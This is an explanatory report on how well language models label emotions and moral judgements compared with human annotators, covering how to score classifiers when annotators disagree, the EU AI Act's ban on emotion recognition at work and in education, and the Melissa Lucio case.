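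The four models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on GoEmotions labels, scored 0.30. The four models were also poor at identifying which comments annotators disagreed about. The correlation between their uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

Some of the mismatch comes from having only three to five annotators per comment. Suppose a large group of annotators would split evenly between six emotions on a comment. If three of them read it and choose three different emotions, a model that matched the large group exactly would still score 0.31. Comments on which no two annotators shared a label made up a quarter of the sample, but only 6% of GoEmotions. Having so few annotators affects RoBERTa's score too, so it can't easily explain RoBERTa's lead. A better explanation may be that RoBERTa had memorized some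 of the comments, because the researchers apparently drew the sample from the whole data set, including its training data.

The models did best on gratitude, where their label shares correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.76. They did badly on realization (0.06 to 0.18), which has few typical words. Three of the four models also used "disapproval" far more often than people did. Inoshita and colleagues suggest that the models rely on words such as "thank". Human observers may do the same, as in the customer-service chats, so a model can closely match their gratitude labels while making the same mistakes about what the writer felt.

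### One scene in seven languages

White lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia, but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen et al., 2026) collects scenes of this kind in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. At least five native speakers labelled each scene with one of 14 emotions, and the majority label counted as correct. Of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the text-only scenes, at 47%, with 58% in English and 36% in Japanese.

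These scores don't show how well the models label emotions in ordinary Japanese. The researchers had three models label the scenes first and removed any scene that got the same label in every language, which probably removed many easy ones. They also wrote the scenes in English with help from GPT-4.5, so the Japanese annotators were judging translations.

Instructing a model in the local language doesn't guarantee that its labels will be closer to those of local people either. On scenes with pictures, Gemma3-27B matched 30% of the Japanese labels when instructed in Japanese and 44% when instructed in English. Models may still represent emotions in partly the same way across languages, since *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found emotion patterns inside models that carried over to eight data sets in five languages.

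### Do models beat people at moral labels?

Skorski and Landowska compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators, who had marked the moral foundations expressed in tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. They estimated the true labels with a version of Dawid and Skene's model. Judged against these estimates, the language models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. The language models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a given foundation, while people missed 52.7%. But they wrongly marked 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for people.

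If 100 of 1,000 texts express care, a model with these error rates would find 81 of them and wrongly mark 145 others. A typical annotator would find 47 and wrongly mark 91. Just over a third of the marks would be correct in both cases, but the model would miss far fewer of the texts that express care, which would help a researcher who wants to find as many as possible.

The comparison is weakened because each language model counted as one of the annotators whose labels determined the estimated truth. This matters most for the news extracts, which had only 1.3 human labels each on average. For many extracts, the estimate used labels from only one person and the language model. The average person had labelled about 110 extracts and the model had labelled all of them, so the algorithm had far more evidence about the model and could easily treat a disagreement as the person's mistake.

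The models also did less well at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On tweets, they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentile of annotators. On Reddit comments, two of the three models ranked at or near the bottom of a group with six human coders. No annotator marked any moral foundation in a post about whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. An independent expert agreed with the models on most of a selection of such posts. The annotators may have missed these moral concerns, or the models and the expert may count more language as moral.

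Models and human annotators can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on moral questions, including whether an excuse was reasonable. In one item, a driver is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies that he stole the car. Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, irrelevance was the annotators' most common reason, at 38%, while the three leading models gave moral wrongness 57% of the time. The difference matters for new cases because an excuse can be irrelevant even when nobody has done anything wrong.

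A model's stated reason doesn't prove how it reached its verdict, and people's explanations of their own verdicts can be unreliable too. The models' verdicts were at best about as good as an ordinary annotator's, and possibly a little worse. The models matched the majority of three annotators 88% to 89% of the time. Judging by how often the annotators agreed with one another, a fourth should match that majority between 88% and 93% of the time.

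### Predicting how people divide

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests whether models can reproduce how people's verdicts divide on a moral dilemma. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. Ten models answered each dilemma as many times as people had. When nearly everyone agreed, the models' verdicts divided in close to the same proportions as people's. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points.

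Some of this gap may come from differences in the texts. The forum's users voted on the original posts, but the models received versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to disguise their origin. The rewriting could have removed details that made people hesitate.

The models' reasons also varied less than people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that the ten most common values in the models' reasons, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in those reasons, while the ten most common in people's reasons made up only 35.2%.

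*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) also found little variation in models' choices. People and models chose which of two patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, should receive a transplant. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their choices, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. When the researchers allowed a coin flip, the models seldom chose it. Tuning the models on a small number of human decisions helped, but didn't fully reproduce people's indecision.

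Asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. One person would probably also repeat herself and return to her favourite values. So a lack of variety is a serious defect if someone treats 60 answers from one model as a survey of the public, but not if they treat the model as a single adviser.

Researchers can also ask a model to estimate the split directly. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried this with four small open models on hate speech, offensive language and abuse. The models tended to give the same few answers, such as 90% to 10% or 80% to 20%, regardless of the text. Adding a few labelled examples to the instructions often didn't help.

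Such a model can have high accuracy and still detect very little. With standard instructions, DeepSeek-7b-chat matched 89% of the majority labels on tweets about immigration and Brexit. But its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.47, the same score a program would get by labeling every tweet non-hateful. When instructed to consider the views of Muslim immigrants and others, the model had the same accuracy but its F1 score rose to 0.65, so it must have found some of the hateful tweets.

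Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help models capture disagreement among annotators. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers were worse at this, while ordinary chat models improved when asked to reason step by step. A likely explanation is that training on checkable answers rewards a single correct answer, which doesn't exist when annotators are divided.

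### Borderline cases and different models

Disagreement between different models is more informative than repeated answers from one model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, including one on moral rhetoric and one on emotive rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 models applied the same written instructions to 100 texts per task. The researchers measured how evenly the models split on each text, from 0 for full agreement to 0.5 for an even split. The average was about 0.08 on texts where the three researchers agreed and 0.24 on texts where they didn't.

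This fits with the weaker results for emotions. Models from different companies are trained differently, so they can label a text near a boundary differently, though one model usually gives it the same label each time. The political science tasks were also simpler, with two possible answers and detailed instructions instead of just a list of 28 emotions.

Fine distinctions are also hard to label consistently outside emotion and morality. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models and professional lexicographers chose which dictionary sense of a word a sentence used. With fine-grained senses, agreement (kappa) was 0.60 between lexicographers and 0.55 between lexicographers and the best models. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers merged similar senses. *VAQUUM* (2025) reports that models shown a picture partly follow people's judgements about vague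 words like "few" and "many", but how closely depends on how the researchers obtain the answers.

A model may contain more information about borderline cases than its answers show. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used models' internal activity to predict what share of people would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Researchers could try the same with annoyance and anger, but they would still need annotators' votes to fit the prediction.

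### How many people is a panel of models worth?

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether different models can replace an equal number of human annotators. About 100 people had already answered the test questions, which asked what follows from a text. The researchers calculated how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the share of people giving each answer as accurately as a panel of 32 models.

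Suppose 60% of people choose one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third. Used as an estimate of these shares, a single person's label assigns 100% to one answer, and its average squared error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. Averaging the labels of m people reduces the error to 0.54/m, so a panel of models with an error of 0.18 would be as accurate as the average of three people's labels.

On the three sets of questions, the 32 models together were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because averaging removes only the errors that models don't share. The figures might differ for emotions, but a builder shouldn't treat a vote among many models as a soft label from many people without checking it against human annotators.

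### What a builder saves, and whose usage the labels reflect

Annotating text with language models is much cheaper than paying people to do it. Inoshita and colleagues put the cost of 640,000 answers at about $400, although two of their four models ran on university computers. Using models also avoids the problem of annotators getting bored partway through a book such as *The Old Man and the Sea*, and it spares people from reading thousands of abusive messages.

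Builders can record which human annotator gave each label. A model's labels reflect the people who wrote its training text, the raters whose preferences shaped it and the person who wrote the instructions, and nobody can separate these influences by looking at the labels. People who write little online, or write in languages with little digital text, will have less influence on the labels. If builders want to know what teenagers in Lagos consider insulting, a model's labels are at best a guess.

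Developers can also use language models to generate training examples. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes classifiers for 23 languages trained on more than a million artificial examples. On some measures, they matched classifiers made only for English. This approach is useful for languages with hardly any labelled data, but real people may express emotions such as anger in ways the model never produces.

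Testing one model against another's labels hides the mistakes they share. Suppose two models label 1,000 messages as angry or not, and both wrongly call the same 100 curt notes angry. Each also makes 30 mistakes that the other doesn't. Each model agrees with people on 87% of the messages, but the two agree with each other on 94%. If a builder treats the first model's labels as ground truth, the second therefore scores 94%, with the 100 curt notes counted as correct answers. Machidon and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral verdicts, where the leading models agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more often than with the human majority.

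A language model's judgments can also affect a study in less obvious ways. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the points that people and models consider relevant to moral dilemmas. Points raised only by people were more often about harm and consequences, while those raised only by models were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. A language model helped decide which points each side had missed, so its judgments may have affected this result.

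### What consistent labels show

In the political science tasks, recent models agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where people agreed best, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all the models except the oldest. The 165 crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. This is good evidence that a capable model can be a better choice than a crowdworker for a task with clear written rules.

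The comparison may favor the models somewhat. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the instructions, although the researchers checked its drafts against the original papers. The three researchers had no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more.

A developer can easily make a model more consistent by turning off most of the randomness in its answers, so that it gives nearly the same label every time. In the GoEmotions experiment, this setting gave the worst match with annotators' shares for all four models. Consistent labels make a study easier to repeat, but they can still be wrong, as when a model always mistakes curtness for anger.

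There may also be no stable human judgement for a model to match. The three researchers agreed on whether a text was emotive only 53% of the time, with alpha slightly below zero. A model could apply its own standard for "emotive" perfectly and still not measure anything the three people had in common. In another task, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, clearer instructions raised alpha between people from 0.27 to 0.64 and also improved most recent models' agreement with people. Rewriting the instructions for that task helped far more than choosing between a person and a model would have.

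Nakamura and colleagues propose using several models to find the texts that need human attention. People first read a random sample to improve the instructions, and then read the texts on which the models disagree. The method saves work but can miss texts on which all the models make the same mistake, so the random sample is still necessary.

They also suggest reporting a range when some texts have no clear label. If 300 of 1,000 messages are clearly angry, 500 clearly aren't and 200 could reasonably be labelled either way, the share of angry messages is between 30% and 50%. A single model that labelled all 1,000 might produce a figure of 41%, and running it again would probably produce almost the same figure.

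## Scoring a classifier when there is no single right answer

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of test messages for which the category it rates most probable matches the stored label. If that label is a majority vote, accuracy doesn't reflect how the annotators' votes were split or how confident the classifier was.

Suppose again that 60% of a large group of annotators hear anger in "Fine. Do whatever you want.", 30% hear sadness and 10% choose neutral. The table scores four possible predictions for this message. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' shares. Entropy, −Σ q ln q, measures how uncertain a prediction is. With three categories, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 1.10 for equal probabilities. The annotators' shares have an entropy of 0.90.

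| Anger, sadness, neutral | Matches majority label | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Yes | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | No | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | No | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When annotators are split between anger and sadness, with anger ahead, accuracy gives the same score to a classifier that reproduces their split and one that is 90% sure of anger. A classifier that puts sadness slightly ahead counts as wrong, though it is much closer to the annotators than the confident one. Accuracy is still a sensible measure if a program has to pick one category, all mistakes are about equally serious and the labels are trustworthy.

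### Divergence, uncertainty and calibration

Divergence is the right measure when a classifier has to predict how readers will divide over a particular message, such as an apology a company is about to send to thousands of customers. It is hard to interpret when each message has few annotators. With three annotators per message, even a classifier that gave the true shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would have an average divergence of 0.37 on messages like this one, because three votes rarely match those shares. The confident classifier would average 0.73, which is 0.36 higher, so developers can still compare classifiers on the same data, but a divergence of 0.37 alone doesn't show that a classifier is bad.

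A moderator who has time to read only 100 of 10,000 messages may just want to find the ones that people will disagree about. For that purpose, developers can calculate the entropy of the annotators' answers and of the classifier's prediction for each message, and correlate the two. This measure doesn't depend on which categories the classifier confuses. The last prediction in the table has the same entropy as the annotators' answers, although it swaps anger and neutral.

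Calibration matters when someone will act on the probability itself. A classifier is calibrated for anger if, for example, 60% of the messages it gives a 0.6 probability of anger are labelled "anger". Developers check this by grouping messages with similar probabilities. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 10% of messages are labelled "anger", a program that gives every message a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell angry messages from the rest. Calibration also depends on whose labels the developers use, so a classifier can be well calibrated for observers' judgements but badly calibrated for senders' own reports.

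### The highest accuracy anyone can reach

If each test label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the best possible program answers "anger" to every message like the one above and is right 60% of the time. For a whole test set, the ceiling is the average share of annotators who chose each message's most common label. If 95% of annotators agree on half of the messages and 60% agree on the other half, no program can score above 77.5% in the long run. Using majority votes as labels raises the ceiling but doesn't make the sender's feelings any clearer. With three votes on the message above, the ceiling rises to 73% if the builders drop ties.

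Comparisons with human accuracy can mislead for a similar reason. Someone who gives her own reading of this message will match another randomly chosen annotator 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A program that always answers "anger" will match 60% of the time. The program scores higher because it never gives a minority answer, so it needn't be any better at reading emotions.

Annotator disagreement doesn't explain every low score. According to Larsen and colleagues, annotators agreed fully on only about 20% of the turns in IEMOCAP. But even on turns with good agreement, the voice model's F1 score was only 0.50, and the text model hardly improved. Much of the error must have come from the models or their mismatched label sets.

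### *Friends*, labelled again

Two standard benchmarks for recognising emotion in conversation, MELD and EmoryNLP, use dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four new annotators label 200 lines from each of four data sets, including these two. The annotators chose one emotion per line from the data set's own list, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth vote. They found strong agreement in only 35% of cases, most of them neutral. Average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.43 for MELD and 0.14 for EmoryNLP.

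Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many lines support several plausible emotions. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why agreement was so much lower for EmoryNLP than for MELD, since both come from the same show. A better explanation is that EmoryNLP's labels include "peaceful" and "powerful", which are hard to apply to a sitcom joke. The MELD annotators also had more than the text to work from. So some of the ambiguity comes from the labels and the missing context.

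The researchers also tested language models without training them on these benchmarks. Scored against the original labels, the best of four models had an F1 score of 0.63 on MELD and 0.39 on EmoryNLP. They then tested eight models with a more lenient rule, counting an answer as correct if at least one person had chosen it. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 93% on MELD and from 74% to 93% on EmoryNLP.

This rule is too lenient to show that the models understand emotion. Suppose five annotators each independently choose "neutral" for 30% of the lines, roughly its share in EmoryNLP. A program that always answers "neutral" would match at least one of them on 83% of the lines. Real annotators don't choose independently, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. But the models did favour safe answers, and at least 80% of the answers they agreed on in these two benchmarks were neutral or positive. A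 fairer rule would credit each answer with the share of annotators who chose it. The always-neutral program would then score 30%.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose using a language model as a judge instead of collecting more human labels. The model gets a line with the preceding conversation and judges separately whether each emotion is plausible, so a line can have several correct answers. The judges agreed moderately with people, with kappas from 0.40 to 0.56 on the two *Friends* benchmarks. The researchers describe the judges' false positive rates as low, but every reported rate is exactly 1 minus the accuracy, so these figures may just be overall error rates. Since language models share many mistakes, developers should first check such a judge against human labels for the same kind of material.

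### Scoring several emotions at once

When annotators can mark several emotions, the shares of annotators who mark each one needn't add up to 1, so developers can't treat them as one distribution. Ohman and Koufakou instead score each emotion separately, with the same penalty as for the yes-or-no answers about who is tall. They report the average penalty over all emotions and passages alongside F1, which they calculate after applying a cut-off to the probabilities.

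The two scores can rank classifiers differently. For the sentence "He was gone and the old man felt nothing", two of the three annotators marked sadness and the other marked surprise. Ohman and Koufakou's hard labels count both emotions as present. With a cut-off of 0.5, a classifier that gives each emotion a probability of 0.95 gets both right. A classifier that matches the annotators' shares, giving sadness 0.67 and surprise 0.33, misses surprise. But the average penalty for these two emotions is 1.52 for the first classifier and 0.64 for the second.

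Even a penalty of 0.64 is hard to interpret alone, because it is the lowest possible for those two emotions when annotators divide this way. Developers should report this minimum, along with the score of a program that ignores the text. For the whole novel, Ohman and Koufakou's measure of disagreement implies a minimum of about 0.19. The annotators marked roughly two of the eight emotions per passage, so a program that ignored the text and gave every emotion a probability of 0.27 would score about 0.58. Ohman and Koufakou's main classifiers scored between 0.55 and 0.68.

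In a similar check on F1, the classifiers do only slightly better than a simple program. Based on the published label counts, a program that marked all eight emotions on every passage would score roughly 0.56 to 0.58 when all the decisions are pooled. The classifiers scored 0.60 to 0.63, and the researchers apparently chose the cut-offs on the same passages they used for scoring, which would raise F1 slightly. These rough estimates suggest that the classifiers had learned little about individual passages. The framework is still useful, and it would be more useful if every comparison included these two simple programs.

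### Two claims about an angry face

Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open when someone smiled. The system worked if it detected smiles, whether or not the employees were happy. People usually make a more ambitious claim about programs that label faces as angry, but it is often unclear what that claim is.

Developers can support the claim that observers would call a face angry by showing the face to new people from the relevant population, with the context real observers would have, and comparing their answers with the classifier's predictions.

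The claim "this person is angry" needs evidence of construct validity, meaning that a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Agreement with annotators isn't enough, because people scowl in only a minority of angry episodes and often scowl for other reasons.

The most direct check is to ask people what they feel, soon after the event and before they learn the program's answer. Their reports should be confidential, since few employees will tell their boss that they are angry with him. Developers then need to count how many of the people the program flagged as angry said they were angry, and how many people who said they were angry the program missed. El-Tawil and colleagues' speech models predicted observers' ratings fairly well but speakers' own ratings much less well, so they would have looked valid without this check.

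Later behaviour can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description of a feeling. If a program detects anger in calls to a phone company, callers with high scores should be more likely to complain or cancel afterwards. But a program could predict cancellations by detecting the word "refund", so researchers should compare callers who have the same problem. Staff shouldn't see the scores during the test, because an angry caller who is quickly put through to a supervisor may calm down and stay.

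As with the brain scans, developers should also test the program in new situations. If a program trained on quarrels about bills has learned to detect loud speech rather than anger, it will probably mistake a cheerful caller in a noisy car for an angry one.

Tests on new populations should compare error rates between groups, because an overall rate can hide a large difference. Suppose a program wrongly flags 5% of calm native speakers and 30% of calm non-native speakers. If non-native speakers make up a tenth of the calm callers in the test, the overall rate is 7.5%, which may look acceptable.

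Researchers can also repeat an analysis with a different measure of emotion. Ryan Sangbaek Kim reports in *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) that conclusions about emotion from 351,734 narratives did not fully hold when the measure changed.

None of these checks is decisive, because people misreport their feelings and angry customers sometimes stay. But the checks have different weaknesses, so a program that passed all of them would probably be detecting anger. Similar checks on a moral classifier can show only whether it predicts the verdicts of new people on new cases, or the verdicts people reach after learning more facts.

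### Costs, cut-offs and abstention

A call centre that transfers angry callers to a supervisor needs a cut-off even if anger has no sharp boundary. The costs of the two possible mistakes can supply one. Let p be the probability that a caller is angry, F the cost of transferring a calm caller and M the cost of failing to transfer an angry one. Transferring has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not transferring has an expected cost of pM. The transfer is therefore worthwhile when

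p > F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary transfer wastes 4 minutes of staff time and a missed angry caller wastes 16, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. If the company used the same scores to close the accounts of angry callers, it might consider a wrongful closure nine times as bad as a miss, which gives a cut-off of 0.9. A caller with a score of 0.6 should get a supervisor and keep the account.

The program can also abstain and leave the decision to a person. If a staff member needs 2 minutes to listen to the call and decide correctly, abstaining has the lowest expected loss for any score between 0.125 and 0.5. Below 0.125, doing nothing has a lower expected loss, and above 0.5, transferring the caller straight away does.

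A human check is most useful when the person can get information that the program lacks, such as the earlier part of a conversation. If people disagree because they have different standards for "angry", a reviewer only adds another opinion, and the company would do better to write a rule about which calls need a supervisor. Developers should also report how often a program abstains, because on the *Friends* benchmarks, a program that answered only when people strongly agreed could get an excellent score mostly by answering "neutral".

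The calculation assumes that the score is a calibrated probability of whatever causes the harm. For the call centre, that is the caller's anger, but for a forum moderator it may be readers' reactions.

Showing the whole distribution makes sense when the user can act on it. An email program could tell someone about to send "Fine. Do whatever you want." that about six in ten readers would hear anger, and she could rewrite it. "60% angry" would be a poor way to put this, because she might think it measures how angry the message is. If two groups of readers are likely to react in opposite ways, she needs a separate figure for each. Ohman and Koufakou recommend that developers also document what the labels represent and where to expect disagreement.

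### The European ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 44*). They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The shortcomings they listed were limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues had raised the same problems in a 2019 review, and the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* cite an article about it.

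The scientific reasons don't explain why the ban covers only work and education. A program that can't detect anger in an employee can't detect it in a customer either, yet the Act doesn't ban using it on customers. The preamble's other reason, the imbalance of power, explains the difference better, because a customer can usually hang up, while an employee who objects to the boss's software may lose her job.

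The guidelines distinguish detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but a program that labels a presenter happy because of a smile is inferring an emotion. Calling the result an "angry attitude" doesn't avoid the ban. By the same logic, a vendor probably couldn't avoid it by claiming that its program only predicts what observers would say. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so employers can still use systems that detect when a driver is tired.

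The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban on inferring emotions at work, which also covers hiring, applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and not to written text. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre that breaks the ban by tracking its employees' anger with webcams and voice recognition. The same company could search employees' emails for anger without breaking this rule, even though outside readers often disagree with writers about the emotions in a text.

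Other laws may still apply. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU privacy law by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

The exceptions are narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices but not general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. It is unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

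The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, delaying some requirements and adding restrictions on sexual deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as simplifying the law while keeping its main provisions. The ban on inferring emotions remains in force, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists it among nine prohibited practices. Emotion recognition outside the ban is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which brings additional obligations.

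### Melissa Lucio's posture

The workplace ban doesn't stop police from using emotion recognition on suspects, for whom a mistake can have far worse consequences than losing a job. The case of Melissa Lucio in Texas shows the danger of reading guilt from demeanour, although a human made that judgement without software.

Police questioned Lucio for hours on the night in 2007 when her two-year-old daughter Mariah died. A Texas Ranger who took part testified that he had concluded from her slumped posture and averted eyes that she had done something and was ashamed of it. A jury convicted her of murder in 2008, and she was sentenced to death. In April 2022, Texas's highest criminal court halted her execution two days before it was scheduled. In 2024, the judge who had presided over her trial found her innocent and recommended that the same court overturn her conviction. Her lawyers argue that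 Mariah died from an accidental fall down a flight of stairs.

The Ranger made two inferences, from posture to shame and from shame to a crime. Exhaustion, shock or grief can also make someone slump and look away, and a mother may feel ashamed that she didn't prevent an accident. Even detecting shame perfectly wouldn't show whether a suspect had committed a crime. A classifier trained on the judgements of investigators like him, and tested on more of their judgements, would score well by repeating his mistake.
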